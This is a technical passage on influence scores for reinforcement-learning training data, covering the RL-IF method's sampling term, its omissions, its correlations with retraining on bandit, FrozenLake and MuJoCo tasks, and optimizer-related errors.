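$$\nabla_\beta\sum_x P_\beta(x)\,g(x)=\sum_x P_\beta(x)\,g(x)\,\nabla_\beta\log P_\beta(x)^\top$$

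This is the score-function identity, and $\nabla\log P$ is called the score. It turns the effect of changed data into an average over the data that the unaltered policy collected. Using the recorded minibatch to estimate that average gives

$$B_j=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_0)^\top$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters at the start of the round. The full recursion is

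$$\Delta_j=A_j\,\Delta_{j-1}+B_j\,\Delta_0$$

The sampling term uses $\Delta_0$, the change at the start of the round, because the policy at that point collected the whole batch. In the round that contains $z^*$, the data already exist, so there is no sampling term.

In the bandit where both levers always give a reward, if the target is the log-odds of pulling left, a left pull gives $A=1-\eta(1-p)/p$. The update is $\eta/p$ and the score is $1-p$, so $B=\eta(1-p)/p$. The two terms add up to 1, as they do for a right pull. RL-IF therefore shows from a single run that an early win keeps its full influence forever. Without $B$, the estimate shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ per round on average, as it does with replay.

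Following a separate $\Delta$ forward for every sample would take far too much computation, so Liu and colleagues start from the gradient of the target at the final policy and work backward. At each step, they multiply this vector by the transposes of $A_j$ and $B_j$. They save the contributions from $B_j$ and add them when they reach the start of the round. At a step that used $z^*$, the sample's score is the inner product of the current vector with $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z^*)$.

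One backward pass gives the scores of all samples in the run. It doesn't need to store a full Hessian, because software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, and the product with $B_j$ needs only gradients. But it needs the parameters at every gradient step, and the toxicity experiment had 9,600 steps. To score a whole episode, we add the scores for every use of each of its time steps.

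### What RL-IF leaves out

In practice, RL-IF replaces a sample's score with the score of its action alone, $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This covers changes in what the policy does in a given situation but leaves out changes in which situations it reaches. Suppose a robot's first action takes it into one of two rooms. If removing an episode makes the left room more likely, later rounds will contain more time steps from that room. The score for an action inside the room doesn't include this change, because an earlier action caused it. This problem doesn't arise for a language model with fixed prompts if we treat each complete answer as one action.

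RL-IF also calculates how changed data alter the *average* update, then multiplies by the slope of the target at the recorded final policy. This can miss the influence of an episode that affects which of several very different policies training ends with. In the bandit where replay gave the wrong sign (−0.012), the true first-order influence of the first win is 0.246. RL-IF's estimate, with its sign changed to match, averages 0.026 over baseline runs, which has the right sign but is about a tenth of the correct size. Most runs end with $p$ near 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero, so the estimate barely reflects that a different second pull would have led to the opposite end.

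Rege's covariance formula avoids this error because it multiplies each continuation's score by its actual final target, but it requires many baseline runs, while RL-IF requires one. RL-IF should be more accurate when batches are large, because chance then has less effect on each update.

Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the final parameters is at most $C/(M^2b^2)$, where $M$ is now the number of gradient steps per round. The proof does not account for the randomness of minibatches, even though the method estimates $B$ from them. The constant $C$ includes a factor of about 1,600, so the formula is more useful for showing how the error scales than for bounding it in a real run. The proof also requires the product of the learning rate, $M$ and the curvature of the loss to be below 1 divided by the number of rounds. As we saw, this product was at least 4.8 on Ant, which is too large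 even for one later round.

### How well the scores predict retraining

Liu and colleagues compared RL-IF with TracIn, the simpler gradient score from the FrozenLake experiment, which multiplies the sample's gradient by the target's gradient. These are the correlations with the results of retraining on fresh data, with standard errors:

| Score | Ant (rank correlation) | HalfCheetah (rank correlation) | FrozenLake (linear correlation) |
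|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 | – |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF without $B$ | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF with $B$ | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

If we treat the errors as independent, the improvement from adding $B$ on FrozenLake is about 1.4 standard errors, and the full method's lead over TracIn is about 0.9. The scores came from the same seeds, so a paired comparison might be more precise. On the two robots, RL-IF's lead over TracIn is between one and two standard errors.

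The low correlations on the robots may come partly from noise in the retraining results, so they don't necessarily mean that the scores are bad. Even a perfect score's correlation with those results can't exceed the square root of the share of their variance that isn't noise. That limit would be about 0.71 if noise made up half the variance between the retraining averages, and 0.2 if it made up 96%.

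Liu and colleagues used the version of RL-IF without $B$ to discard harmful samples in windows of up to five rounds, and matched ordinary PPO with 42.8% fewer episodes on average. But they retrained on the recorded batches after discarding the samples, so this result doesn't test whether the scores predict what happens with fresh data.

### Whether changed sampling matters over many rounds

Hu and colleagues warn that errors may compound exponentially. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, who conclude that the sampling term is often smaller than the rest.

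The two positions are compatible, and a bound that Liu and colleagues prove shows why. Let $\rho_h$ limit the size of the sampling effect in the $h$-th later round, relative to the effect of replaying that round. Over $H$ rounds, the relative error from ignoring changed data is then at most

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}(1+\rho_h)-1$$

If $\rho_h$ is 1% in every round, this limit is 1% after one round, 64% after 50 and about 1,900% after 300. If $\rho_h$ falls as $1\%/h$, the limit is about 7% after 300 rounds. The second case matches the falling learning rate that the theorem on logarithmic growth assumes.

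The true influence can grow exponentially relative to the replay estimate. In the bandit where both levers always pay, with a learning rate of 0.01, the true influence is only 1% larger than the replay estimate after one round, but 20 times as large after 300.

A two-round experiment contains only one altered batch, so it would find at most the 1% difference. A correlation might not reveal even a large difference. In this bandit, leaving out $B$ multiplies the scores of all episodes from the same round by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The nearly equal correlations on Ant and HalfCheetah show that $B$ didn't help rank the removals after one altered batch, but they don't rule out a sampling effect that changes all the scores by the same factor.

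To explain why $B$ mattered more on FrozenLake, Liu and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the typical size of the score and divide by the curvature. The result is about 18,000 times larger on FrozenLake than on Ant. But for small steps, their bound on the sampling effect in a round doesn't divide by the curvature. Without that division, the figures are 0.012 for FrozenLake and 0.0012 for both robots, only a tenfold difference. The bound also depends on the size of the gradients and the number of steps, so this comparison is rough too.

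A more direct test would run each removal twice, once with the recorded later batches and once with fresh ones, and compare the effect sizes as the number of rounds increases.

### Errors that also occur on fixed data

Gradient scores can be inaccurate even when the later data stay the same. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow a change through a fixed sequence of batches. It finds that one of the largest errors comes from assuming that a model was trained with plain gradient descent when it was trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

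Removing a sample changes AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters, and both changes affect later steps. Deng and colleagues trace how the change in the gradient affects the parameters and the averages together. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73.

RL-IF's formulas assume plain gradient descent, but the Ant and HalfCheetah policies were trained with Adam. Correcting this would also require passing the gradient change that $B$ describes through Adam's averages. Deng and colleagues tested their correction on image classifiers and language models with fixed data, so its benefit in reinforcement learning is still unknown.

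Even with the right optimizer, a first-order estimate becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises or as more training follows the removal. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001. That is about as low as RL-IF's correlations on the two robots, although none of the data had changed. The first-order approximation, the wrong optimizer or noise in the retraining could therefore explain RL-IF's low correlations, even if the sampling term has no large error.

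Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of the first-order error for each sample from the original run alone. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. We could use a similar formula for reinforcement learning to identify which scores to distrust, but it would also have to include the error from changed sampling.

### Choosing which episodes to retrain without

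An inaccurate score can still reduce the amount of retraining. Suppose we score the 64 episodes of a round and use fresh runs to measure only the 16 with the highest scores. A random choice of 16 would include the episode with the largest effect 25% of the time. If scores and true effects are normally distributed, the chance rises to about 42% when their correlation is 0.2 and about 90% when it is 0.69.

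The correlation of 0.69 is close to RL-IF's result on FrozenLake, but that experiment scored single records over two rounds. For complete episodes over a full training run, the correlation could be much lower. We can check by also retraining without a few randomly chosen episodes that the score ranked low. If some of them have large effects, the score isn't a safe way to decide which episodes to skip.
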